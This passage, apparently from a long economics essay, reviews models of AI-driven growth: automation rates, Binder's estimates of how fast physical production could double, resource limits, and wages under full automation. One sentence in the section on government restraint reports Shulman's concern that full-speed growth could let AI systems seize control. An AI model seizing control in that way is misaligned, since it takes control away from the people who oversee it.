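Jones and Tonetti then model a feedback loop in which higher output funds more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. They use Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find. One simulation continues the pattern of American business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. Jones calls this case "Moore's Law everywhere", after the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years.

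The March 2026 draft, which warns that "the numbers may change", gives these results for growth in income per person:

| | Past pattern continues | Moore's Law everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | explosion, after about 2100 | infinite income before 2060 |
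| If people always do 3% of tasks | growth ends near 0.5% | growth eventually slows |

In the first simulation, income in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. Whether machines eventually do everything makes no visible difference for about 75 years.

In a third ending, between the two in the table, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Long-run growth is then Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth, set at 1%, and Φ measures the strength of the feedback from output to ideas and back. If the past pattern continues, Φ is 0.95 and long-run growth is 19% a year, though the economy takes a very long time to get there. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%, and anything above 1 gives explosive growth. Φ is about 2 in the fast simulation. The slow future is close to the line between steady and explosive growth, so we can learn little from its long-run growth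 rate.

The projections have changed between versions. In January, growth reached at least 5% in every scenario over the next 75 years, but in March it reached only 2.5% by 2075 if the past pattern continued. Jones's slides from May show growth in the fast case reaching 13% in 2040 instead of nearly 10%. The projection of a slow start changed less, with the gain in income by 2060 falling from 19% in January to 13% in March. Jones and Tonetti issued a newer version through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November.

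The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%. Actual American growth has been much slower, so its dates are better read as years after machines everywhere begin to improve as quickly as the simulation assumes.

### Are tasks complements?

The weak-link argument requires σ to be below 1. Nobody has measured σ across tasks directly, but most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as an upper limit on σ, because they also reflect firms' freedom to move tasks from people to machines. They also note that although computing power grew enormously, the share of business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, as we would expect if tasks are complements. This is good evidence about computers that did a limited set of tasks, but it doesn't show what would happen with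 machines that kept taking on new tasks.

One reply to the argument is that even if tasks are complements, meaning that none can replace another, people whose work machines take over can move to the tasks that remain. Suppose a firm has twenty workers, each doing one of twenty tasks, and every product needs all twenty tasks. If machines take over nineteen of the tasks, all twenty workers can do the last one, and the firm can make twenty times as much.

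The formula for free software leaves this out because it holds the supply of every other task fixed. In the cognitive example, with σ at 0.3, infinite cognitive work raised output by 19%. If cognitive work employs half of all labour, and all those workers moved to manual work and did it as well as the people already there, the supply of manual work would double. Output would then rise by about 48%, or by 138% once the stock of machines and buildings had also doubled.

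That is a serious correction to the one-off calculations. It matters less for Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which already move workers to the remaining tasks. Growth in the simulations is slow because machines take over few tasks each year, which frees few workers.

The reply also has limits. A programmer who moves into nursing may be bad at it, and the other nineteen tasks need enough machines and materials for twenty times the output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats the speed at which physical capital can reproduce itself as the main limit once machines have replaced labour. The gain also happens only once, though a twentyfold increase would still mean growth of about 4% a year if spread over 75 years, or 35% a year over ten.

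### How fast can automation go?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, when capital's share of income is steady, growth in output per person is roughly

g ≈ h + x / (1 − σ),

where h is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, set at 0.5% a year, and x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. (This leaves out a small drag from other sources, which fades over time.) With σ at 0.3, growth of 30% requires x to be about 21%, compared with 1.7% in the historical data. At 1.7%, machines take about 41 years to take over half of the remaining human tasks. At 21%, they take a little over three.

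The exact value of σ matters less than the rate of automation. For any σ between 0.2 and 0.5, explosive growth requires an automation rate of 15% to 24%. The disagreement is mostly about whether AI can speed up automation roughly tenfold.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. They calibrate it on decades of data, so it can't reflect what we may have learned in the last few years. It has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular, and it has no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. Coey admits that proposing such additions is much easier than building a model with them. Davidson and colleagues' network of research sectors provides some of what is missing.

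The blogger Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around 2030, and the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once no weak link depends on human labour. That follows from the model, but the date is much less certain. The blogger bases it largely on METR's time horizons and similar benchmarks for cognitive work, and assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern. Self-driving cars are a reason to doubt that assumption. Jones notes that people still do most of the driving more than twenty years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless cars. General-purpose AI may shorten such delays, but we can't work out by how much from coding benchmarks.

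In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they call annual growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely". They suggest 4–5% as a baseline, which would still be more than double the American norm.

The best-known small estimate is from 2024, an earlier stage of the debate, when the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise total productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on each, as Liang (2026) explains in the essay *谁想体验一把集体失业？*. If AI saved 14% of the cost of 5% of tasks, for example, productivity would rise by 0.7%. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, roughly ten times as much.

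Acemoglu treated the range of tasks that AI could do profitably as fixed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, notes that the evidence on cost savings came mostly from tasks that are fairly easy for AI. Acemoglu's method can still be used to estimate what a fixed set of AI abilities is worth, but it's a poor guide to a decade in which those abilities keep growing.

### Are the last tasks the hardest?

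Even fast automation might stall before it reaches every task. Jones and Tonetti rely on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Evolution gave people excellent vision and balance but little talent for arithmetic. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, including calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

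Coey answers that researchers don't spread their effort evenly. When one task holds back the whole economy, automating it becomes very profitable, so investors will pay for work on that task. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, supports this with a model in which machines improve at a task by collecting data on it. If tasks are complements, capital flows towards the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps advancing.

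Incentives can't help if a task is impossible to automate. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), people can keep a task merely because automating it costs too much when computing power is limited, but if computing power grows without limit, human work persists when at least one essential physical task can't be automated with any amount of computation. Rewiring a building doesn't look like such a task, since an electrician is a physical system that can do it, but comforting a patient might be if the patient wants a person to do it.

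Tasks of that second kind may not stop an industrial explosion. Bayesian Investor argues that the work people keep won't be needed to expand production. Building more factories doesn't require professional athletes, for example. But if people spent more and more of their income on human services, cost disease would still slow growth in measured output, even as the number of factories rose rapidly.

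### An observation that would separate the two views

The most useful number to watch is the automation rate for physical and messy work. Historically, about 2% of remaining human tasks have been automated each year, and explosive growth needs a rate of about 20%. If robots as able as people arrive around 2030, the rate should jump within a few years, on building sites and in care homes as well as in software firms. If it is still 2–4% in the mid-2030s despite much better AI, 30% growth by 2040 would be very unlikely. Researchers would need a better way to measure the rate than asking a chatbot, such as regular surveys of whether people or machines do each task on a fixed list.

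A second test tracks computers' share of income, using figures that governments already collect. When machines get cheaper at a fixed set of tasks, their share of income falls, as it did for computers after 2000. If computers' share showed a lasting rise while the price of computing kept falling, that would suggest AI was taking over new tasks faster than cost disease could shrink that share. Investment in data centres is a poor substitute for this measure, because companies are spending in advance on income they may never earn.

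So far the data fit both Jones's view and the view that capable robots are four years away. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effects on American productivity and jobs appear small, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They attribute the recent rise in productivity growth mainly to causes that came before generative AI spread.

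## How fast physical production could double

If robots could do all the work of mining, building and manufacturing, growth would depend on how long the economy's factories, machines and power stations take to build a second set of themselves. Recent estimates put that at roughly a year with today's technology, though the first doubling would take several years.

### Why machines that build machines have a doubling time

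In the earlier formula for a fully automated economy, g = sA − δ, the stock of machines grows at a constant rate, so its doubling time is fixed. If machines can build 80% of their own value in a year while 10% wears out, the stock doubles about every 16 months. Doubling would take about 32 months if half of the new machines went to households, or if instead machines became twice as expensive to build.

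Machines also have to last long enough to more than replace themselves. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) models a robot population that grows by itself only if robots build new ones faster than old ones retire. If robots last five years on average, each must build more than one robot every five years.

A short payback time doesn't guarantee a short doubling time. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour. It would pay for itself in six weeks. The price is plausible, since a humanoid robot needs roughly the same kinds of parts as a car. But six weeks of earnings buy a second robot only if somebody has the factory space, steel and electricity to make it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that outside investors could pay for robots faster than the robots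 could pay for themselves. With that investment, growth would depend on how fast people or machines can build.

Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up. If machines can build A times their own number in a year, and each new machine starts work after T years, then the growth rate g, ignoring wear, satisfies

g = A · e^(−gT).

With A at 0.7, the stock doubles in 12 months with no delay and in 19 months with a one-year delay. If the machines were ten times as productive, the stock would double in five weeks with no delay, but would still take five and a half months with a one-year delay.

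### A two-industry economy

A real economy has to expand many industries at once, and each needs the others' products. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast such an economy can grow. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* describes his model, in which each activity uses up some goods and produces others. The problem is to find the mix of activities that lets the supply of every good grow at the same, highest possible rate.

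A hypothetical economy has only a steel mill and a machine works, which use the same kind of machine. Each machine at the mill makes 20 tons of steel a year. Each machine at the works builds two new machines a year, and each new machine takes 10 tons of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out every year.

With 100 machines, the best split is 50 at the mill and 50 at the works. The mill makes 1,000 tons of steel, exactly enough for the works to build 100 new machines. After a year, allowing for wear, the economy has 190 machines, so it doubles about every 13 months. Moving 10 machines in either direction would cut the number of new machines to 80, because there would be either too few machines at the works or too little steel.

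Growth in this example is finite even though the example includes no wages. *Even if workers could live on air* (2014) makes the same point about an economy in which robots build robots and wages are zero. The amounts that industries need from each other still limit how fast that economy can grow.

### Binder's calculation for the United States

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, applied von Neumann's method to the American economy. He started from an input-output table, which records how much each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s and used them in 1945 to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

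The latest detailed American table covers 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns. Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds how fast these wear out, typically 10–20% a year for equipment and 2–4% for buildings. It then replaces the workers with robots and servers. It counts one robot as about four full-time employees because a robot hardly ever stops. It counts one server as about 130 employees, at a cost of $425,000 including the server's share of the data centre.

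The remaining step is to solve

x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

where x lists the output of every industry. Ax is what industries use up, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital they need to grow at rate g. Nothing goes to households. Von Neumann's maximum is the value of g at which all industries can grow together without any of them running short.

Binder finds that this economy would double in about a year, and in well under two years with construction delays. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives growth rates for each step of the calculation, which convert to these doubling times in months:

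| Costs included | Today's operating hours | Round the clock, with normal stops | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Plus robots and compute | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Plus dearer mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Plus construction delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Plus moderate consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

The table assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The results are similar for other rich countries, although Binder couldn't find reliable data for China.

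The fastest-growing economy differs from today's mainly in how much of its output goes back into production. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery's share of output rises from 1% to 17%, and construction's from 5% to 20%.

Binder calculates that if people consumed half of the output, the economy and the supply of goods for people would both double every 20 months. This figure seems to leave out construction delays, since it is about twice the doubling time for round-the-clock operation without them. Including the delays would raise it to about 28 months.

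Binder measures physical output rather than GDP because prices would change so much. If car production rose a hundredfold and the price of a car fell by 99%, spending on cars would stay the same. In the earlier example of cost disease, a hundredfold improvement in the tasks that machines do raised total output by only 98%. A hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings, so factories could double their production every year for almost seven years while measured output only roughly doubled. Jones could therefore be right about GDP and Binder about steel. Steel production is the better guide to how many drones a country could build, while GDP is the better guide to how much better off people would feel if they mainly wanted things that machines can't make.

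### Why the first doubling takes several years

Suppose 80 of the 100 machines in the two-industry economy start at the steel mill and can't move. The works can build only 40 new machines, so after wear the stock grows by 30% in the first year. If all the new machines go to the works, the stock grows by 79% in the second year, close to the maximum of 90%.

The American economy is similarly lopsided, making plenty of consumer goods and services but not much machinery or metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change with 71 industries and a planner who directs all investment without letting anyone's consumption fall. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months. Energy takes longest, because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. If half of output goes into investment and construction delays average six months, energy production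 doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later.

Converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, since most are already in use and houses are poorly suited to manufacturing. Investors would also outbid households for machinery and construction workers. Binder therefore expects physical goods to get more expensive at first, and thinks factories might employ more people during the boom.

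Unlike real investors, the planner never builds the wrong factory. On the other hand, companies will probably have built many robots and automated factories before robots can do everything, which would shorten the wait.

### From human hands to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes a first stage, before robots are good enough to replace manual workers, in which AI systems watch people work through cameras and tell them what to do. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better workers would double it, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers who moved to manual jobs would double it again.

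A tenfold increase looks too high. Forethought assumes the best firms are about three times as productive as the average. Official data in *The AI Industrial Explosion* show a much smaller gap, with a plant at the 90th percentile producing about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder attributes only about a third of the productivity differences between plants to factors AI could supply, such as better management. Doubling the number of manual workers also could not double output without more machines and materials.

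In the second stage, robots replace the workers and autonomous factories copy themselves. Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways. The first uses American manufacturing, which produces about half the value of its physical capital each year. This suggests a doubling time of two years, or about one if AI runs the factories much better. The second starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Having to build new factories, and build them quickly, raises that estimate to between one and two years, and cheaper labour lowers it to about one.

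These estimates support Binder's less than they seem to, because he was one of two people who suggested the factory method to Forethought. After considering how the real world would differ from its assumptions, Forethought expects an initial doubling time of a few years.

Growth could then speed up, because industries usually cut their costs as they gain experience. If a robot becomes half as expensive to make, robots can multiply twice as fast. Forethought thinks the cost would halve after the number of robots had doubled between one and five times. Suppose the doubling time starts at a year and halves after every three doublings. Nine doublings, or 512-fold growth, would then take a little over five years instead of nine. If the doubling time halved only after every five doublings, the same growth would take seven years.

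Binder finds that even existing methods could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. An automated mine needs no offices or driver's cabs. In an economy that doubles every year, building a machine that lasts thirty years also makes little sense if a cheaper one lasts ten. Some older methods would become attractive again. For example, a steel mill from 1947 used more workers but less machinery per ton of steel than a modern one.

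The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things from tiny parts. Forethought estimates how fast this could go by looking at how quickly living things reproduce. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Larger and more complex organisms generally reproduce more slowly, which suggests that an economy that has to copy chip factories might also double slowly. But Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* that large animals grow slowly partly because they have to find food. He points to chickens bred for meat, which grow very large in six weeks when food is plentiful. People also need years of education, while a trained AI model can be copied.

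We can't infer how fast factories could eventually copy themselves from fruit flies, which don't have to make microchips, or from learning curves, since Forethought's most aggressive extrapolation gives a doubling time of less than a second. The last part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the materials and energy that solar power needs. It estimates that thin panels designed to last one year instead of 25, together with the factories that make them, could double in roughly ten days to three weeks. Nobody yet makes this type of panel at scale, and Binder says robots and chips might hold growth back more than energy does.

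### Energy, metals, land and heat

Oil would run short first. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building five times today's stock of capital would take at least 2.5 trillion barrels, while about 1.5 trillion remain. Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times as large as today's, and coal could support an even larger one, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

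The economy could instead run entirely on electricity from solar panels or nuclear plants. Assuming round-the-clock operation and no construction delays, this would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 17 or 18. The solar figure includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder accepts is too little. In his essay, he estimates that the doubling time of an all-electric economy would be closer to two years than one.

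Metals would gradually get more expensive. Copper is the main worry. Miners now dig ore that is about 0.5% copper. In an economy ten times as large, they would have to use ore that is about 0.15% copper, which would roughly triple the equipment they need per ton of copper. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them takes at least a hundred times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, though, and iron is plentiful. Because mining is only about 1% of output, even large increases in its cost would slow growth only slightly.

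Land would limit growth later. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that solar panels on all of the world's land would supply about 330 times as much energy as people use now, enough for eight doublings. Panels on a tenth of it, an area nearly as large as Russia, would be enough for five. Shulman points out that most sunlight falls on the oceans, where floating panels could collect it.

Nuclear power would need much less land, but all its energy ends up as heat. After about seven doublings of today's energy use, roughly a hundredfold increase, this heat alone would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Waste heat is therefore the one physical limit that could stop growth on Earth altogether, though only at about that scale. Shulman expects heavy users of energy to move into space at that point.

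### Reasons to expect longer doubling times

Industry averages can hide a bottleneck, because even a small industry can hold up a large one if nothing can replace its product. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and those machines are hard to build quickly. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that doubling the production of such chips every year might be the main obstacle. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but said he hadn't investigated the problem in detail.

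Robots and compute might also cost far more than he assumes. His essay says that even a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, but in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, making both ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. A tenfold increase is not extreme, because the plausible range for the computing power that matches a human brain spans four orders of magnitude.

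Limited demand could also slow growth. Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. Growth beyond that would need some other purpose, such as an arms race or enormous construction projects. If the people in charge wanted neither, they might build fewer factories.

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible, but thinks it provides very little evidence about how likely one is. That seems right, because the input-output tables describe what happens after robots can do the work. To argue that robots will be able to do it, Binder relies mainly on the fact that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s. Binder infers that robots have lacked only a good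 enough controller, which AI could supply. This shows that hardware can do skilled work, but not that it can do every job quickly and cheaply. If a few tasks still needed people, workers freed from other jobs could do them for a while, as the previous section explained.

### Could governments say no?

Regulations in rich countries already make it hard to build houses, factories and power stations. Binder thinks such rules would slow an industrial explosion but not prevent it, because some country would allow it and become far richer and stronger than the rest. Shulman told 80,000 Hours much the same, and gave the United Arab Emirates as an example of a country that attracts investment by making it easy to build.

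Nuclear power is an obvious counterexample, since many governments have restricted it for decades despite its benefits. Shulman replies that the benefits were modest. France got cheap electricity from its reactors but couldn't supply the whole world, and no country became militarily helpless because it had too few reactors. An automated economy could export its products everywhere and equip an overwhelming army.

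This reply works better for a large country than for a small one. A small haven would have to import chips, machine tools and ore, and the countries that sell them could refuse. If the United States, China and their main suppliers agreed on limits, a defector might need years to build its own supply chain. Those countries would also have to keep the limits in place while the possible gains from dropping them kept growing.

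Shulman thinks the great powers might agree to slow down. Growth at full speed could let AI systems seize control, upset the balance of military power or produce new bioweapons before anyone had defences against them. Elections every four or five years also can't keep up with an economy that doubles every few months. But he doubts that the powers would slow growth drastically, especially if voters knew that a little more growth would cure deadly diseases. Even a treaty that allowed only one doubling every five years would permit growth of about 15% a year.

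## What would happen to wages and to labour's share of income

Wages could keep falling even if the economy doubled in size every year. The average wage equals output per worker times labour's share of income, so it falls if labour's share shrinks by a larger factor than output per worker grows. If output per worker rose a hundredfold, labour's share could fall from 60% to 0.6% before the average wage fell. Most models of full automation predict that labour's share would shrink towards zero, but their predictions for wages differ.

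### A hundred times more capital per worker

The change in the shares depends mainly on σ, which here is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. In the production function that Trammell and Korinek use, σ is constant and

capital's share ÷ labour's share = c · (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ),

where K/L is capital per worker and c is a constant that reflects the starting shares.

Suppose capital starts with 40% of income and labour with 60%, a ratio of 0.67, and capital per worker then rises a hundredfold. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.0067 and capital's share to about 0.7%. With σ at 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio rises tenfold to 6.7 and capital's share to about 87%. The same function also gives output and wages:

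| σ | Capital's share | Labour's share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 1.7 times as high | 2.7 times as high |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 6.3 times | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 87% | 13% | 21 times | 4.6 times |
| Infinite | 98.5% | 1.5% | 41 times | unchanged |

Workers earn more in the third row, where they receive 13% of income, than in the first, where they receive 99%, because total income is so much larger in the third.

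Most estimates of σ today are below 1, so extra capital alone would raise labour's share. That share would vanish only if AI made machines much better substitutes for people. The table leaves out this change in technology, and wages can fall during the change.

### Wages tied to the cost of compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out where wages would settle once AI could do all work, including physical work. In his model, each kind of work requires a finite amount of compute to do what one person does, and the supply of compute grows without limit.

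Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't grow forever unless that work also expands or becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include producing energy and feeding people. Other work is supplementary, meaning output can keep growing even if the amount of it stays fixed. He suggests hospitality, the arts and perhaps academic economics as examples. Since the number of people is limited, the economy ends up using compute in every bottleneck. It may leave some supplementary work to people, but only if they do it for less than the compute would cost.

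If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

Y = A · (Q + H),

where Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace every worker, and A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. People and machines now add to each other's output instead of multiplying it. A worker earns A times the compute needed to replace them at the hardest task they can do, measured by its computing cost.

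In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers each produce as much as 10 units of compute, the data centres hold 1,000 units, and each unit produces $5,000 a year. Each worker earns $50,000, and labour gets half of all income. If the data centres grow to 99,000 units, each worker still earns $50,000, but labour's share falls to 1%.

Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, and a human brain's at between 10^15 and 10^18. Eight billion brains would therefore still have far more capacity in total than the world's computers. If computing capacity doubled every ten months, as the stock of AI chips has recently, it would match that total in roughly 11 to 19 years. Labour's share of income would then be at most a half, and about eight years later at most 0.1%. This assumes that software could by then match people at everything, using no more computation than a brain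 does.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group couldn't earn less than they did before AGI, because they could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. He accepts that this argument fails if the zone and the AGI economy compete for land or energy, though he expects AGI to expand the supply of both. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, add that his comparison starts from an economy with no automation. They doubt that workers would gain if the starting point were today's partly automated economy.

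### A race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates how wages might change as machines take over more tasks. In its model, tasks are complements, and machines first take over those that need the least computation. Automation pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer tasks, but investment pushes them up by giving those workers more machines to work with.

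| Scenario | Tasks that machines take over | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | grows about 2% a year | rise almost as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | all within 20 years | eventually grows 18% a year | rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | all within 5 years | takes off sooner | collapse after about 3 years |
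| Bout of automation | many at once, but never all | keeps growing | collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Wages can collapse while some tasks still need people. The simulated economy starts with 4.6 units of capital per worker. If that ratio stayed the same, wages would collapse once machines could do 82% of tasks. Beyond that point, there are more workers than the remaining tasks require, so some have to compete directly with machines and accept what a machine earns.

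With these parameters, wages fall from about 1.4 to 0.5, a drop of nearly two thirds. A worker in this model would also produce 0.5 without machines. Restrepo's guarantee therefore holds, but it means only that wages won't fall below what people could earn without machines, which is much less than they earn now.

The speed of automation matters as much as its extent. With these parameters, wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Between 9% and 18%, wages grow more slowly than output, so labour's share shrinks towards zero. Above 18%, wages collapse. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth of 30% a year required automating about 21% of the remaining tasks each year. The 18% limit is the rate at which capital can grow in the simulations, so if factories could copy themselves faster, automation could go faster before wages collapsed.

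These simulations hold technology fixed apart from automation. If AI also speeds up research, wages can recover after a collapse. Technology would have to improve about 2.8-fold to bring wages back to their starting level, which would take 52 years at 2% a year or 11 years at 10%. A resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, would hold wages down. When Korinek and Suh assign such a resource a 10% share of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario.

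For now, more automation may still raise wages, but only up to a point. *Resolving the Automation Paradox* estimates that labour's share of income in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is above the level that would maximise wages. Evidence on AI itself is mixed. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, cites research that links AI to more jobs in European occupations exposed to it, but fewer jobs in American areas where firms adopted it.

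### When more machines raise wages

Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If labour and capital are the only inputs, and doubling both doubles output, newcomers with the same skills as the locals don't lower wages once investment has caught up with the larger workforce. If their skills differ, the locals' total pay rises, although locals whose jobs suit the newcomers best may lose.

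Better robots can still lower wages by drawing investment away from the tools that people use. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, capital can go either into robots that work alone or into equipment for workers. Wages rise only if

g_B > α/(1 − α) · g_A,

where g_B is the rate at which technology makes workers more productive, g_A is the rate at which robots improve, and α is the exponent on equipment. With α at one third, workers' productivity has to improve at least half as fast as robots do. At the historical rate of about 2% a year for workers, wages would fall if robots improved by more than 4% a year.

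Natural resources make the outlook for wages worse, because extra machines and people have to share the same land. If land keeps a fixed share of income and only machines improve, wages rise in the long run only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers, is less than 1 divided by that share. With a land share of 5%, σ has to be below 20, so wages can still rise when machines are good but imperfect substitutes for workers, but not when they are perfect substitutes, however small land's share is.

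### Comparative advantage

A person who is worse than a machine at everything still has a comparative advantage in the task where they are least far behind. Suppose a machine can cook 100 meals or write 1,000 letters a day, while a person can do only ten of either. The person should cook, because cooking ten meals saves a tenth of the machine's day, while writing ten letters would save only a hundredth.

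This gives the person something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee a good wage. If a machine costs $1,000 a day to rent, the cook can earn up to $100. If machines multiply until the rent falls to $50, the cook can earn at most $5. Meals would also get cheaper, but $5 would buy the ten meals the cook made only if the ingredients were free.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that scarce land and energy could make food unaffordable. Suppose the land that feeds one person could instead power machines that earn its owner $40,000 a year. Nobody would grow food there for less, so a worker who earned $30,000 couldn't live on wages alone. Without AGI, wages that low would eventually reduce the number of workers, which would push wages back up. Machines that can do any job would prevent that recovery, because they could keep working as long as they earned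 enough to pay for their energy.

Barnett gives a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These are guesses, not model results, and he thinks faster innovation could raise wages for many years first. But land might become scarce sooner than his "long run" suggests. By Binder's figures, covering all of the world's land with solar panels would support only about eight doublings of energy use, and those doublings could take as little as eight to sixteen years during an industrial explosion. Energy from space or nuclear fusion would delay the scarcity. If wages did fall below subsistence, people with other income could still eat, so much would depend on who owned the capital.

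Horses are the usual precedent for machines reducing the value of labour. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, notes that the combustion engine greatly reduced the economic value of horses, even though horses and humans still have comparative advantages relative to each other. Total spending on horses hasn't approached zero, according to Trammell and Korinek, but *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out that there are far fewer horses than before the car. The remaining spending is therefore divided among fewer horses, whereas the human population won't shrink to match the number of well-paid jobs.

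One reply in the discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless* is that people will keep inventing profitable ways to work with machines, as they always have. This seems likely as long as machines lack some human abilities. But Trammell and Korinek argue that people have a finite set of abilities, and that machines with all of them could do any new job too.

### Demand for work done by people

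Some customers may want a person even when a machine does the job better. Korinek expects this demand to last longest in childcare, therapy, sport, the arts and religion, and perhaps in deciding what AI systems should value. He thinks other protections for human jobs, such as distrust of machines and laws that require a human doctor or judge, will probably weaken as people get used to AI.

Thompson and colleagues doubt that any amount of compute could replace an athlete, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay to see. Restrepo answers this kind of objection with the example of an AI therapist that is always available, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired. He doubts that many people would insist on a human. His argument is more convincing for therapy than for sport, because patients mainly want to get better, while a faster robot wouldn't make a race between people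 less interesting.

Even a little demand for human work could support high wages. If output per person rose a hundredfold, people would need to spend only 0.6% of their income on human work to keep the average wage at its starting level. If they spent 5%, the average wage would be about eight times as high. But if buyers would accept a machine instead at some price, that price limits what workers can charge, and labour's share still shrinks towards zero as the economy grows.

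Demand for human work could also fade or reach only a few workers. Korinek and Suh suggest that a robot priest might eventually pass for a human one. As machines improve, customers who insist on a person will have to give up more and more quality. Childcare would spread income much more widely than sport, because a nursery needs an adult for every few children, whereas a few star athletes can entertain billions of viewers. Most customers would be people with income from capital, so if a few people owned nearly all the capital, wages would depend on their tastes.

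### Physical tasks that stay expensive to automate

In a numerical example from *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, cognitive and physical work are equally important, but physical work takes ten million times as much compute to automate. Compute grows by 22% a year. Labour's share halves after 11.5 years, when machines take over the cognitive work, and falls to zero after about 92 years, when they take over the physical work as well.

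The second date is very uncertain. If compute doubled every ten months, that date would come after 22 years instead of 92. The ten-million-fold gap is also at the top of the range that the paper's figures imply. At the bottom of that range, physical work would need only a hundred times as much compute, and machines would take it over after about 35 years even if compute grew by only 22% a year.

Thompson and colleagues expect cost to delay automation for longer. They cite an estimate by Svanberg and colleagues (2024) that people would remain cheaper than machines for some visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year.

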